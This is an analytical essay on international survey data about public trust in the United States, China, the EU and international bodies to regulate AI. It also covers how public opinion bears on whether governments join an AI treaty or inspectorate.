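Some respondents trusted a country to regulate AI even though they had never heard or read anything about it. In Kenya, 49 per cent had never heard or read anything about AI, and 62 per cent trusted the United States to regulate it. Those shares add up to 111 per cent, so at least 11 per cent of Kenyans must have been in both groups. In India, 35 per cent had heard nothing about AI and 89 per cent trusted their own country to regulate it, so the overlap was at least 24 per cent.

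People asked whether they trusted a country to regulate AI were probably giving their opinion of the country in general. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* supports this interpretation. In Turkey, 57 per cent of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. The equivalent figures for trust in China were 55 and 21 per cent. General goodwill would still help a government persuade its public to accept a treaty, but a trade war or a bombing campaign could destroy that goodwill without any change in AI policy.

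Trust was also higher among people who were optimistic about AI. Among Brazilians who were more excited than concerned about AI, 58 per cent trusted the United States to regulate it, compared with 30 per cent of those who were more concerned. The Star's *Study: Trust in AI strongest in China, low-income nations* (2025) reported a UN Development Programme survey of 21 countries in which more than six in ten people in developing countries had faith that AI served society's best interests. Some of the trust in the United States may therefore come from hope about AI, and it could fade if AI began to take call-centre jobs.

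Pew interviewed Nigerians and Kenyans in person. Politeness to the interviewer might have raised the African figures somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Pew also interviewed Mexicans, Brazilians and Argentines in person, and their answers were not especially favorable to anyone. Nigerians, moreover, expressed doubts about their own country.

The wording raises more serious doubts, because Pew did not specify whose AI the United States would be regulating. A Kenyan could trust American officials to supervise OpenAI in California and still object if they decided which AI a hospital in Nairobi could use. "Effectively" is also ambiguous, because a competent regulator can still favour its own companies. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports on a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the consultancy Public First. Clear majorities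 in 11 of the countries thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, but the article says this did not make China the most trusted.

Shortly before the trust questions, Pew described AI as something designed to learn human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. Someone thinking of a phone that understands spoken commands might be happy for the United States to regulate AI, but not to hold the 52 per cent of votes over a superintelligence that MacAskill's plan would give it.

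### What had changed by 2026

Pew began its fieldwork twelve days before Donald Trump returned to office, so the 2025 figures partly reflect how people saw the United States before his return. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) introduced a larger Pew survey of 37 countries. The comparison of regulators covered 12 countries and regions, according to *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, CGTN.

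In seven middle-income countries, a median of 43 per cent of people trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35 per cent for the United States and 34 per cent for the EU, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). People in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China more than either the United States or the EU.

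The difference between the 27 per cent who trusted China in 2025 and the 43 per cent a year later may reflect which countries were surveyed, not a change in opinion. The 27 per cent is the median for all 25 countries in the 2025 survey, most of them rich. In the nine middle-income countries in that survey, the medians were 39 per cent for China, 50 for the United States and 42 for the EU. These medians are also a poor baseline, because none of the places that The News International names took part in 2025. Pakistan, for example, has been close to China for decades and might have given the same answer then.

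Broader polls give better evidence that the United States has lost ground. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Miner, 2026) found that China now had the better image in most of the countries Pew surveyed. The United States still led in only six, according to *China and Xi are seen more favourably than the US and Trump* (CNA, 2026). *New poll shows eroding global trust in Trump and America* (Razdan, 2026) reported that 23 per cent of people across 36 countries had confidence in Trump to do the right thing in world affairs. China may not have gained everywhere, since both powers lost trust in another poll, described in *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership* (Ruberry, 2026).

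Fewer people probably trust the United States to regulate AI now than in early 2025, because trust in a regulator closely follows how much people like it in general. How far trust has fallen in Nigeria, Kenya or India is harder to guess, since all three were unusually favourable to the United States to begin with.

### Polls about international rules

The EU was the only organisation of states on Pew's 2025 list, and it makes laws for its own members, so opinions of it are a poor guide to what people would think of a UN agency or a new inspectorate. Some of the 42 per cent of South Africans who trusted the EU might welcome an African seat on a global board, and some of the others might reject the EU because South Africa has no say in it.

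Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne came closer to the question in a survey with the accounting firm KPMG. They polled more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024, and about three-quarters thought AI needed international laws. But the survey was online, so in poorer countries it reached mainly people with good internet access. Respondents also did not have to say who should enforce the laws or what their own country should give up.

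Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey* reports that majorities in every region supported government regulation of AI. Support was strongest in Africa and the Middle East, where people were also most positive about AI's benefits. This is evidence that concern about controlling AI is not limited to rich countries. We can't tell from these results whether people had deepfakes, job losses or human extinction in mind, which would each require different rules.

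Matching surveys have also covered the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to a global treaty. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, found that Americans and Chinese each trusted their own government most to govern AI and the rival government least. Chinese respondents may have been cautious about criticising their government, but Pew found similar distrust among Americans, 13 per cent of whom trusted China to regulate AI while 76 per cent did not.

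If Li's rankings included an international body, it must have ranked below the respondents' own government and above the rival's. That would give both publics some reason to accept a neutral inspectorate as a second choice. They might like it less if they learned that the rival could veto its decisions, as it could under the 2025 draft agreement to prohibit superintelligence.

In Ghassim and Pauli's surveys on world government, opinion changed when the question specified that the government would be democratic. A useful poll about an AI body would be similarly specific. It could describe an agency able to stop training runs, randomly vary who respondents are told controls it, and ask whether they would still want their country to join if that meant slower access to new medicines.

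### Who decides whether a country joins

Governments negotiate treaties, and in most countries the public never votes on them. India's cabinet can ratify a treaty without a vote in parliament. In Kenya, the cabinet approves a treaty and the National Assembly then considers it. Few voters in either country would choose a candidate because of an AI treaty unless it became an unusually prominent issue.

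The US Senate can reject a treaty that most Americans support. In 1999 polls found that about eight in ten Americans favoured a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. The treaty needed 67 votes, and for most senators the issue would not decide an election. American opinion on an AI treaty would matter mainly if it persuaded the last few senators needed to approve it.

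Governments also join organisations that their publics have little enthusiasm for. Brazil signed WAICO's agreement although 46 per cent of Brazilians distrusted China to regulate AI and only 32 per cent trusted it. Signing may still be consistent with public opinion, because someone who distrusts China as a regulator may want Brazil to take part in writing technical standards. Policy was closer to public opinion in India, where the government stayed out of WAICO and joined the American Pax Silica.

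In a few countries, voters can stop their government from joining an international body. Switzerland's government wanted to join the United Nations in 1986, but about three-quarters of voters rejected membership. The country joined only in 2002, after 55 per cent had voted in favour. Voters can also take a country out, as the British did when 52 per cent chose to leave the EU in 2016. An AI body might need its members to stay for decades, through many changes of government, so public hostility could do more damage after a country had joined than before.

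Governments' views therefore matter much more than Pew's figures in deciding whether a country joins. Officials' distrust is also better informed than most respondents' views about whether promises are kept. Nigerian health officials had to plan around COVAX's late deliveries, and Malaysia's trade ministry has to deal with American chip licences, while someone who likes American films and universities may never have heard of either. But official distrust can also be self-interested, because a government that wants AI for surveillance has reason to keep foreign inspectors out.

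The survey suggests where resistance to joining would come from. A French president who joined a US-led body in early 2025 would have had to persuade a public in which seven in ten people distrusted the United States on AI. In Nigeria only 11 per cent did, so the government could probably have joined without much protest, and a refusal would most likely have come from officials who doubted the terms. Better terms might win those officials over, whereas advertising America's good intentions would target people who already believed in them.
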